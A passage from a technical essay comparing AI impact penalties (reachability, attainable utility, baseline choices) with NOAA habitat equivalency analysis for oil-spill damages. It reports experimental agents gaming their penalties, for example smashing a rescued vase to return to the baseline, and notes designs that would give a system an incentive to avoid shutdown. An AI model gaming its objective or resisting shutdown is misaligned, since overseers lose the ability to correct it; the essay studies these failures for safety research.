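| Attainable utility, rewards from 0 to 1, average per goal | At most $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ | At most $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Future tasks | At most $1-\gamma^n$ | Bonus lost on tasks now impossible, at most 1 |

### How fast the penalty grows

A measure passes the Box test if it penalizes pushing the box into the corner more than the alternative, but it could still get the proportions badly wrong. For example, suppose a room has ten vases that the robot can break but not mend. If we ignore the robot's position and travel time, the state is the list of vases that are still whole, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. Each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases under undiscounted relative reachability is $1-2^{-k}$.

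The attainable utility penalty for breaking a vase depends on the goals used to calculate it. If each goal is to keep one particular vase whole, every breakage removes a tenth of the total attainable utility. If the goals are random, as in *Conservative Agency*, each arrangement of vases has a random value between 0 and 1, and the robot loses only the difference in value between the best arrangement it could have reached and the best one it still can. These figures follow from the published formulas but do not appear in the papers. Attainable utility is expressed here as a share of a goal's maximum possible value.

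| Measure | 1 vase broken | 5 vases broken | 10 vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Attainable utility, random goals | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per vase | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Relative reachability penalizes breaking ten vases only twice as much as breaking one, and after the first few, each further breakage adds almost nothing to the penalty. Random goals have the opposite fault. They add almost no penalty for the first vase, because the best of the 512 remaining arrangements is usually nearly as good as the best of the original 1,024. The penalty is proportional to the number of vases broken only if the designer names the vases. So the number of repairable harms that equal one permanent harm depends on the choice of states or goals as much as on $\gamma$.

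### Attainable utility in SafeLife

The early puzzles had at most dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. A robot moves through the grid and earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Fragile green patterns nearby can fall apart if the robot touches or even approaches them. According to the paper, the existing side-effect penalties needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

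In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested a side-effect penalty in SafeLife. The game has billions of states, too many for a table of values, so they trained a neural network to compress the robot's view into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They compared the result with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without the penalty. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the robot.

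| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

Turner and colleagues also tried a naive penalty on any difference from the starting state. On most of the static tasks, this protected the green cells better than the attainable utility penalty did, but the robot earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the robot wandered and usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues think the robot earned more under attainable utility partly because that penalty barely penalises reversible acts, such as moving a crate and putting it back. This explanation fits their proof, but the side-effect score can't confirm it because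 the score measures how far the green cells have moved, not whether anyone could restore them.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. With a larger $\lambda$, the robot stopped moving. Adding more auxiliary goals made the results worse, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small puzzles.

### Learning what can be undone

When there are too many states to list, a system has to judge from experience whether it could undo an action. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies side by side. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to the start. Before each forward action, the system estimates the reset policy's expected reward afterwards. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failed one, the expected reward is the probability that the reset will work. When the estimate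 falls below a threshold, the system cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy.

In a small grid puzzle, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 led to 78% fewer occasions when a person would have had to intervene, without slowing the robot's progress. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many interventions. The threshold blocks actions rather than penalizing them, so the robot can take an action just above it without penalty but can't take one just below it.

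With a reset policy, the robot learns to avoid a state only after getting stuck in it or in a similar one. The method treats a state as irreversible after a set number of failed resets, so it can mislabel a state that a more skilled policy could reverse. It also treats all interventions as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty.

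A second approach looks for an arrow of time, a quantity that tends to rise as events unfold. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, let a system act at random and train a neural network $h$ to give later states higher values than earlier ones, with a constraint that stops the values from growing without limit. Going back and forth across a room leaves $h$ unchanged on average, while breaking a vase raises it for good. The system's reward becomes

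$$r_t - \beta \, \max\big(h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\, 0\big).$$

In a grid of 49 squares with vases, $h$ rose by about the same amount each time a vase broke, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is roughly a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. Under relative reachability, the penalty does not grow in proportion to the number of broken vases.

But the estimate depends on who is acting. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of someone who practises *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of mending pottery. In recordings of this person's work, broken vases come first and whole ones later, so $h$ would rise with each repair. Using an agent that acts at random avoids this problem, but such an agent explores large worlds poorly. Random behaviour also makes some easy repairs look impossible, since a robot that moves at random will knock over a stack of cups far more often than it rebuilds one.

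The surroundings can also make $h$ unreliable. When the researchers added a clock, $h$ partly tracked the clock. In a world without friction, where every motion looks equally natural in reverse, $h$ carried no information. Two states can also have the same $h$ even if neither can be reached from the other, so an unchanged value doesn't guarantee that a change is reversible.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes a simpler method, which trains a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first when they are presented in random order. If the prediction is always right, something irreversible probably happened between the observations, but if it is no better than chance, the system has probably moved between them in both directions. Nobody has to label examples, because the recording contains the correct order. The paper proves a link between this ordering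 and the chance of returning to an earlier state within a fixed number of steps, and uses the prediction to discourage or block actions that look irreversible.

Habits can produce a fixed order too. If a robot always visits the kitchen before the hall, the network learns to put the kitchen first, even though the robot could turn round. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility within a fixed window of time, which misses repairs that take longer, and for applying one threshold to every situation. It replaces the trained predictor with an estimate that the system updates as it acts, over a horizon the designer can change without retraining. It also adds a rollback that returns the system to an earlier state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a later benchmark for learning without outside resets, with an explicit scale of reversibility.

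### Weights, repair costs and computation

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in relative reachability. One is that it gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about keeping some states reachable than others. Krakovna proposed extra weight on particular states for Armstrong's bucket. In relative reachability, this weight would be a factor $w_x$ on each term of the sum, and a system could learn it from human feedback.

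The measure also counts only the time a repair takes, not the money or other resources it uses. Suppose a hospital can recover a corrupted database in one step by paying a specialist firm a million dollars. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is at most 0.01, the same as for a file that an administrator can restore for free. The researchers suggest adding a term for the reward a system would have to give up while reversing the change, but they do not work it out.

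Finally, nobody can compute the exact reachability measure for a large world, because it covers every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states, which leaves open who picks them. Attainable utility takes much less computation because it needs only one value function per goal, but the designer still has to choose the goals.

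*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues, much as Armstrong did, that a deviation measure needs some notion of which effects are bad. A robot's movements change the weather slightly and, in a chaotic world, might also contribute to a hurricane. Only the hurricane matters, although both changes are permanent.

Turner and colleagues are betting that a measure needs very little guidance of this kind. If most goals depend on the same things, such as working equipment and a clear floor, then protecting a few arbitrary goals will usually protect the right one. The SafeLife results support this for damage that interferes with many goals. They give less support for losses that matter for only one purpose, such as the bucket of bath water in Armstrong's example, because random goals give such losses no special weight.

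*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the idea of attainable utility but changes how it affects the system's decisions. The paper uses it to design a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh the aims above it. Under the formula with $\beta$, by contrast, a large enough task reward can always outweigh the impact penalty.

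Nayebi's agent may not see the whole state, so it compares its beliefs before and after an action. With $p$ and $p'$ for those beliefs and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ for a set of auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1, the penalty for a single step is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\mathbb{E}_{p}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u_i]\right|.$$

This formula has no term for how long a change takes to repair. If one utility is 1 when a door is shut and 0 otherwise, opening the door gets the same penalty as burning it down. Reversibility affects the penalty only if some utility depends on it. One example is Nayebi's utility for whether the off switch still works.

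*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values $Q_i$ with arbitrary scores. Earlier researchers tuned $\lambda$ by hand, but this method adjusts it while the system is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that keep an error rate near a chosen target. This gives a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Adjusting $\lambda$ makes the system more or less cautious overall, but it doesn't change the ratio between the penalties for reversible and permanent changes.

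## The comparison state and credit for repair

The choice of baseline in an impact measure determines whether a system gains anything by repairing what it broke. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the system began.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing at its latest step, but had acted as it did before that.

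Suppose a hospital robot moves a chair, a nurse then dims the lights, and a few steps later the designer calculates the penalty. In the starting state, the chair is in its old place and the lights are bright. Under inaction, the chair is still in its old place but the lights are dim. Under stepwise inaction, the chair is in its new place and the lights are dim, so the robot's earlier move no longer counts as a change.

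NOAA's *Scaling Compensatory Restoration Actions* (1997), a guide for trustees, defines the baseline for damage claims as the condition the resources would have been in without the incident. This resembles the inaction baseline, because both are predictions that change over time. But the legal baseline removes only the incident, so in an oil spill case the tanker still makes its voyage without spilling oil. The inaction baseline removes everything the system did, including its task.

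### The Sushi and Vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines on two puzzles with a conveyor belt. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. A robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way takes no extra time. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it increases the robot's penalty if the baseline is the starting state. Robots with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties took the dish away. The researchers call this *interference*, which means that the system prevents a change it did not cause.

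In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, many of the robots rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, where the system undoes its own work to get closer to the baseline. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. Once the robot has no more points to earn, even a small penalty is enough reason to destroy the vase. For the penalties that failed outright, none of the eight values of $\beta$ tested prevented offsetting.

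| Penalty | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | No interference | Offsetting |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No interference | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Interference | Offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Interference | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Interference | Offsetting |
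| Attainable utility, losses only | Interference | Offsetting some of the time |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Interference | Offsetting |

With the stepwise baseline, every penalty passed both tests. Unreachability passed Sushi only because the robot could not return to its exact starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and taking the dish would not have lowered it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, reports that in an earlier version of the experiment a penalty for losing reversibility did make the robot take the dish.

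Two other sets of tests gave similar results. When Krakovna and colleagues repeated the Sushi test in 2020 with their future-tasks bonus, the robot interfered in every attempt without a baseline and never with an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the robot interfered an average of 0.64 times per attempt without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline. In tests by Turner and colleagues, attainable utility with a starting-state baseline made the robot block a pallet that was moving towards a person. With an inaction baseline, the robot put a vase it had rescued back on the belt.

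Undiscounted reachability avoids offsetting because it does not penalise reversible changes. A robot that has rescued the vase can still put it back, so it can reach every state it could have reached otherwise, and its penalty is 0. With discounting, the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than they would have been, which counts as a small loss. Counting gains brings offsetting back even without discounting, because an intact vase makes more states reachable than a broken one.

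Unfortunately, the same property removes the reward for repair. If a robot can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$, then it can reach from $s$ anything it can reach from $s'$, by going through $s'$. Without discounting and with a fixed baseline, moving to $s'$ therefore cannot reduce the penalty. (This follows from the formula but is not stated in the paper.) If a robot blocks a corridor with a crate it could move, it incurs no penalty for leaving the crate there for a year, and clearing the corridor does not lower its penalty. The penalty gives it a reason to clear the corridor only if leaving the crate there would lead to an irreversible loss.

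### What a system gains by mending

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly so that a system would not be penalized repeatedly for a single action. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), points out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline therefore also gives the system no reason to stop a harmful process that its task required it to start.

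In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simplest stepwise penalty misses such delayed effects, so designers add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what will happen if the system does nothing from now on. The robot is then penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. By the next step, the baseline includes the open door and the coming breakage. Closing the door would save the vase but would not reduce the penalty, so the robot leaves it open. With an inaction baseline, the vase is intact in the comparison world, so the robot has a reason to close the door.

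The table below gives a numerical example of the dilemma. Its values are derived here from the definitions and do not appear in the sources. Suppose a system breaks a pump at the first of five steps and could mend it in one step. Each difference in the pump's condition counts as a deviation of 1, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting over time. "Losses only" means that the designer counts a broken pump as a loss and a mended one as a gain.

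| Baseline | Break | Each step of waiting | Mend | Total if mended at step 2 | Total if never mended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state or inaction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the inaction baseline, mending the pump promptly reduces the system's penalty by 4. Under stepwise inaction, mending it doesn't reduce the penalty, and if the penalty also counts gains, mending adds as much to it as breaking the pump did. In a more alarming case from Krakovna's post, a car accelerates towards a red light where someone is crossing. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the system incurs no further penalty for driving on and would probably incur one for braking.

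The inaction baseline has the opposite fault. If the system rescues a vase instead of breaking a pump, and the penalty counts gains, the penalties are the same as in the first row. The system is penalized 1 for the rescue, 1 for every step the vase stays whole, and 0 once it smashes the vase. It is therefore rewarded for breaking the vase by the same calculation that rewards it for mending the pump.

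A refund has the same problem. Naiff and Goel review a penalty, proposed by Charlie Griffin and colleagues in 2022, on the *change* in distance from the baseline at each step:

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t).$$

When these terms are summed with discounting, everything cancels except the final distance, $\gamma^T d(s_T, b_T)$, assuming the system starts at the baseline. A system that breaks the pump and mends it before the end therefore receives a total penalty of zero, however long the pump was out of order. With an inaction baseline, a system that rescues a vase can likewise cancel the penalty for the rescue by smashing the vase.

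### Which changes should be undone?

Krakovna's post distinguishes effects that are part of the task from those that are only a means to it. The robot should close the door, because opening it was only a means, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because rescuing the vase was the task. The post proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the robot earns points at every step while the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue, it stops earning them when it smashes the vase. If the designer cannot change the reward, they could reset the baseline to the current state each time the system earns a reward, which would make the rescued vase part of the comparison.

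Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to continuing rewards. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the system ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Some tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And a system that keeps earning points after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and bar the system from undoing them. This would protect the rescued vase and still allow the robot to close the door, but somebody has to supply the graph. They call offsetting an unsolved problem in their 2021 paper.

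Naiff and Goel argue that an incentive to undo recent changes is often useful and seldom very harmful. Undoing old changes is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on them. If a system moved a company's records to a new server two years ago, moving them back could break what staff have since built on the new one.

### Charging only for losses

Under the Oil Pollution Act, a polluter owes less if it repairs the damage quickly, because interim losses accumulate until the resource has fully recovered, as in the first row of the table. The polluter doesn't gain by destroying benefits, because NOAA defines an injury as an adverse change and improvements therefore don't add to what the polluter owes. If a cleanup happens to leave a beach with more nesting birds than before, the operator would not owe less for driving the extra birds away.

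The "losses only" penalties in the Vase experiment do not follow the same rule. Discounted relative reachability counts only losses of access, and a world full of broken vases is a little harder to reach once the robot has rescued a vase, so the penalty still made the robot destroy the vase. Trustees, by contrast, decide which changes are adverse, looking for effects such as lower survival or poorer reproduction.

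To do the same for an AI system, a designer needs separate measures of harm and benefit. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define them by comparing a person's utility after an action, $U_a$, with what the same person's utility would have been after some default action, $U_{\bar a}$. The expected harm and benefit are

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, U_a - U_{\bar a})\big],$$

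and $b - h$ equals the overall difference in expected utility. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. But the first treatment harms nobody, while the second kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it. A system that gives extra weight to $h$ prefers the first treatment, as doctors do.

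Combined with an inaction baseline, this removes the dilemma. The broken pump counts as a harm until the system mends it. The rescued vase never counts as a harm, so the system gains nothing by smashing it. However, the system is not penalized for smashing it either, because the vase would have broken anyway. To protect the vase, the designer would have to reward benefits too, which could encourage the system to make improvements that nobody asked for.

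Counting only losses does not create credit for later repair if the comparison is still stepwise. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative effects but uses the stepwise baseline, so a later repair does not reduce the penalty already incurred. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also records harm separately at each time step, against an alternative action, so repair cannot cancel harm recorded earlier.

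The method of Richens and colleagues requires the person's utility function, a default action, and a causal model that predicts what would have happened to the same person under the default action. Designers may need only a rough utility function, since knowing that people prefer working pumps to broken ones is enough for the example above. Outcome data alone cannot supply the causal model, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment.

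The choice of default matters just as much. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts an outcome as harmful only if its utility falls below a default level, and says that the verdict depends heavily on the level chosen. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives an example in which one option leaves a patient with a utility of 0.5 for certain. The other is a gamble that gives full health, worth 1, with probability $1-p$ and an outcome worth 0 with probability $p$. If the default is full health, the certain option causes a harm of 0.5 and the gamble an expected harm of $p$, so the gamble is less harmful whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If the default is 0.5, the certain option causes no harm, so it is less harmful than the gamble for any $p$ above zero.

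The designer also has to choose how much more harm counts than benefit. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of this approach, discusses a case in which trial data show only that a new treatment, compared with the old one, benefits between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harms the rest. If harm and benefit count equally, the new treatment is at least as good as the old one. If harm counts more than twice as much, the new treatment is always worse. For weights in between, the data are not enough to determine which treatment is better.

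### Disputed baselines in damage claims

A polluter owes less if the baseline is lower, so the two sides of a claim have opposite interests in estimating it. Suppose a marsh beside an old refinery provides 60% of the services of a healthy marsh, and a spill cuts this to 20%. The loss is 40 percentage points, rather than the 80 it would be against a healthy marsh, and the debt stops growing once the marsh is back at 60%. If the operator can show that the marsh was at 50% before the spill, the annual loss falls by a quarter.

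The comparison is harder when an ecosystem is already declining. Suppose a spill permanently destroys an eroding marsh that would have provided 100 units of service in the first year, 5 fewer each year after that, and none after 20 years. Compared with the marsh's condition on the day of the spill, the loss is 2,000 units over those 20 years and continues forever. Compared with what would have happened without the spill, the loss is 1,050 units and ends after 20 years, even though the marsh never comes back. The legal definition requires the second calculation, so both sides have a large stake in the forecast of erosion.

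NOAA acknowledges that good data about a site before a spill are hard to get. Trustees may use historical records, similar sites that the oil did not reach, or measurements from the damaged site once it seems to have recovered. Old records can miss a recent decline, no two sites are identical, and measurements after recovery are reliable only if the site has fully recovered. Trustees can sometimes count the damage directly instead, for example by counting birds that the oil killed, but that count does not show how many of those birds would have died that winter anyway.

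Chance complicates the AI baselines in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should not interfere with the person in those cases, and should avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over both outcomes describes neither, so the robot needs to know which one would have occurred. They do not know how to give it that information outside a simulation. Trustees can partly solve the problem by comparing the damaged marsh with a similar one nearby that goes through the same storms.

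### When doing nothing causes harm

Both inaction baselines work badly if the system already controls something dangerous. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that under stepwise inaction, such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash in the comparison world would have spilled it anyway. The ordinary inaction baseline can fail too. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the system takes over from a human driver at speed, the car is already moving in the starting state.

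Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it should be what happens by default, however bad, so that the system is not penalized for events it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* similarly describes the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. A default baseline makes sense in the sushi example, because the customer would have eaten the sushi without the robot. It makes less sense in the car example, because the system's own driving created the situation in which letting go of the wheel is deadly.

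One remedy is to replace "do nothing" with a sensible routine, such as staying in lane. Krakovna and colleagues mention this for the car but say such a routine is hard to define for tasks in general. In the discussion under Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggests training a simpler policy to stand in for normal behaviour. Another commenter asks whether the system could compare each option with the current state, in which the pedestrian is still alive. Turner replies that this would give the system a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, since being switched off is a large change from being on.

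Damage law avoids part of this problem by defining an incident as a "series of occurrences having the same origin". If a captain steers a tanker towards a reef and then abandons the wheel, the baseline is a voyage without the grounding. The captain cannot argue that the ship was already going to hit the reef when he left the wheel. A similar rule for AI would compare the car with one that had driven normally from the start, so both the crash and the spilled coffee would count. The designer would still have to define normal driving.

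## Temporary and permanent loss on one scale

Once trustees have settled on a baseline, they can estimate how far a damaged marsh will fall short of it each year. Habitat equivalency analysis adds up these shortfalls, whether they end after a few years or last forever, then works out how much new habitat would produce an equal gain. According to Holland & Hart's *DOI Finalizes Long Awaited Overhaul of the Natural Resource Damages*, a rule that the US Interior Department finalised in 2026 lets trustees use this method in a streamlined procedure for hazardous substance claims.

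### How habitat equivalency analysis works

NOAA divides the method into four steps:

1. Estimate what percentage of its baseline services the damaged site loses in each year, from the injury until recovery.
2. Estimate what each acre of a replacement project would gain in each year of its life.
3. Divide the total loss by the gain per acre, which gives the number of acres owed.
4. Work out what that many acres would cost. The polluter can pay this sum or build the project to a standard that the trustees set.

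The unit is the *service-acre-year*, which is everything one healthy acre provides in one year. A 20-acre marsh that provides half its usual services for a year loses 10 service-acre-years. To add up losses from different years, trustees discount them. With an annual discount rate $r$, a loss $t$ years from now counts for $(1+r)^{-t}$ of the same loss today, so at 3% a service-acre-year lost next year counts as 0.971. NOAA's reason is that people would rather have a resource now than wait for it.

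In a compact form, NOAA's formula for the number of acres owed, $P$, is

$$P = J \cdot \frac{V_j}{V_p} \cdot \frac{\sum_t (1+r)^{C-t}\, \ell_t}{\sum_t (1+r)^{C-t}\, g_t}.$$

$J$ is the number of injured acres, and $\ell_t$ is the fraction of its baseline services that an injured acre loses in year $t$. $g_t$ is the gain from an acre of the replacement in year $t$, as a fraction of the same baseline. $C$ is the base year, in which the discount factor is 1. The ratio $V_j/V_p$ compares the value of a unit of service at the two sites and equals 1 when the replacement offers services of the same kind and worth.

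If a shortfall $\ell$ still remains after the last year of the forecast, $N$, the sum in the numerator gets one more term to cover the rest of time:

$$\frac{\ell\,(1+r)^{C-N}}{r}.$$

This term is finite because each year's loss counts for a little less than the one before. With $r = 0$, every year's loss counts in full, so the total grows without limit.

The method needs a single percentage for each stretch of habitat. According to *Restoration Scaling Approaches to Addressing Ecological Injury* (Baker, Domanski and colleagues, 2020), its requirements include that damage be uniform within each stretch and that trustees be able to convert several injuries into one figure. A marsh with heavily and lightly oiled patches therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

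### NOAA's oiled marsh

NOAA illustrates the method with an invented spill. In 2000 a grounded tanker covers 20 acres of cordgrass marsh with heavy oil. The trustees use the density of grass shrimp as an indicator of the marsh's health. The density falls by half, so they put the marsh's services at 50% of baseline. Workers replant the grass by the end of 2001. The marsh recovers at a constant rate from 2002 and reaches baseline at the end of 2009. The table shows some of the ten years, using a 3% discount rate.

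| Year | Average share of services lost | Service-acre-years lost | Discount factor | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% | 10.000 | 1.000 | 10.000 |
| 2001 | 50% | 10.000 | 0.971 | 9.709 |
| 2002 | 46.875% | 9.375 | 0.943 | 8.837 |
| 2005 | 28.125% | 5.625 | 0.863 | 4.852 |
| 2009 | 3.125% | 0.625 | 0.766 | 0.479 |
| All ten years | | 60.000 | | 55.106 |

For the replacement, trustees choose a nearby site that already provides 25% of a healthy marsh's services. After some regrading and planting, its services rise from 2002 onwards and reach 100% at the end of 2011. NOAA assumes that they stay there forever. Each acre then gains 21.015 discounted service-acre-years, and the polluter owes

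$$\frac{55.106}{21.015} = 2.62 \text{ acres}.$$

This may look like very little for damage to 20 acres, but the damage lasts ten years and the new marsh is supposed to be permanent. The years after 2011 supply 18.061 of the 21.015 units. If the new marsh failed at the end of 2050, an acre would gain only about 15.3 units, and the polluter would owe 3.6 acres. (This figure follows from NOAA's tables but does not appear in them.)

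Schemes that let developers destroy habitat if they restore some elsewhere use a simpler version of the same calculation. They apply a multiplier to the area a developer must restore, and *Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity* (2025) describes how to set that multiplier with a discount rate. In the simplest case, where the whole gain arrives 20 years late, a 3% rate gives a multiplier of about 1.8.

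### If the marsh never recovers

Suppose the replanting fails, and the marsh stays at 50% forever. NOAA does not work out this case, but the formula covers it. The marsh loses 10 service-acre-years every year, and at 3% the endless series adds up to

$$10 \times \frac{1.03}{0.03} = 343.3.$$

The permanent loss is therefore 6.2 times the temporary one, and the polluter owes 16.3 acres of new marsh instead of 2.62. Once mature, 13.3 of those acres would replace the services the damaged marsh no longer provides each year. The other 3 acres make up for the years before the new marsh matures.

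The next table repeats the calculation at other discount rates. All figures except the temporary case at 3% are new calculations from NOAA's assumptions. The acres in the first row are the formula's limits as the rate approaches zero.

| Discount rate | Loss if the marsh recovers | Loss if it never recovers | Ratio | Acres owed if it recovers | Acres owed if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
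| 0% | 60.0 | No limit | No limit | 0 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 58.3 | 1,010 | 17.3 | 0.82 | 14.3 |
| 3% | 55.1 | 343.3 | 6.2 | 2.62 | 16.3 |
| 7% | 49.7 | 152.9 | 3.1 | 6.83 | 21.0 |

The discount rate determines how much a permanent loss counts. At 3%, losing something forever counts as much as losing it for 34.3 years without discounting. The figure is 101 years at 1% and 15.3 years at 7%, a more than sixfold difference. The rate hardly affects the temporary loss, which ends too soon for discounting to matter much.

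The discount rate has little effect on the acres owed for the permanent loss, because the replacement is also permanent and the rate affects both sides alike. For the temporary loss, the acres owed fall almost to zero at low rates, because even a small patch of marsh that lasts forever will eventually provide more than the damaged marsh lost in ten years.

The same arithmetic gives the number $N(T)$ of repairable harms that weigh as much as one permanent harm. Write $\delta = 1/(1+r)$ for the annual discount factor. If a harm removes a resource entirely for $T$ years, and the resource then comes back in full, the loss is

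$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^{T-1} = \frac{1-\delta^T}{1-\delta}.$$

A permanent harm costs $1/(1-\delta)$. As a share of the permanent loss, the temporary one is therefore $1-\delta^T$, which gives

$$N(T) = \frac{1}{1-\delta^T}.$$

| Time until repair | $N$ at 1% | $N$ at 3% | $N$ at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 101 | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| 10 years | 10.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 years | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
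| 100 years | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

For any positive discount rate, $N$ is finite and shrinks as repair takes longer, as a usable weighting requires. The rate must also be defensible, because a ten-year harm counts as a tenth of a permanent one at 1% and as half at 7%.

### The same expression in AI penalties

The expression $1-\delta^T$ has the same form as discounted unreachability, the penalty of $1-\gamma^n$ that Krakovna and colleagues apply to a change the system can undo in $n$ steps. If a step lasts a year and $\gamma = \delta$, the penalty equals the temporary loss divided by the permanent loss. This link is derived here and does not appear to have been published in either field.

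The two numbers match only under certain conditions:

- *The loss is total until the repair is finished.* NOAA's marsh recovers gradually, so it loses less than the formula implies. For a ten-year harm at 3%, $1-\delta^T$ is 0.26, but the marsh loses only 0.16 of what it would lose if it never recovered.
- *The repair is exact.* A new marsh elsewhere does nothing to reduce unreachability, while trustees would count it in full.
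- *The repair begins at once and takes the fastest route.* The definition of reachability uses the best available policy, whether or not the system will follow it. Suppose a repair takes one year but nobody starts it for 19 years. At 3%, unreachability puts the harm at 0.03 of a permanent loss, and habitat equivalency analysis puts it at 0.45.

The impact measure must also penalize a harm only once, when it occurs, whereas a measure with a fixed baseline penalizes it again at every step until it is repaired.

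Under these conditions, the match also holds when the repair is uncertain. If $T$ is random, the expected loss as a share of the permanent one is $1-\mathbb{E}[\delta^T]$, which is again the formula for unreachability, with $\delta^T = 0$ if the repair never succeeds. If a repair has a 90% chance of taking one year and otherwise never succeeds, the expected loss at a 3% discount rate is 0.13 of a permanent one, over four times the 0.03 for a repair that is certain to work in a year. The 10% chance of permanent loss accounts for 0.10 of the 0.13.

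Krakovna and colleagues come close to this accounting elsewhere in their paper. To capture delayed effects, they sum discounted reachability over all future steps, then multiply by $1-\gamma$ to get an average. Multiplying service-years by $1-\delta$ likewise gives an average, which expresses the amount lost as a share of a permanent loss. Without that factor, the loss is $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, the limit that Turner and colleagues proved for attainable utility. A goal that gives a reward of 1 per step corresponds to a resource that provides one unit of service per year.

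Trustees multiply the share by the size of the injury, $J$. Unreachability has no such multiplier, which explains its magnitude insensitivity.

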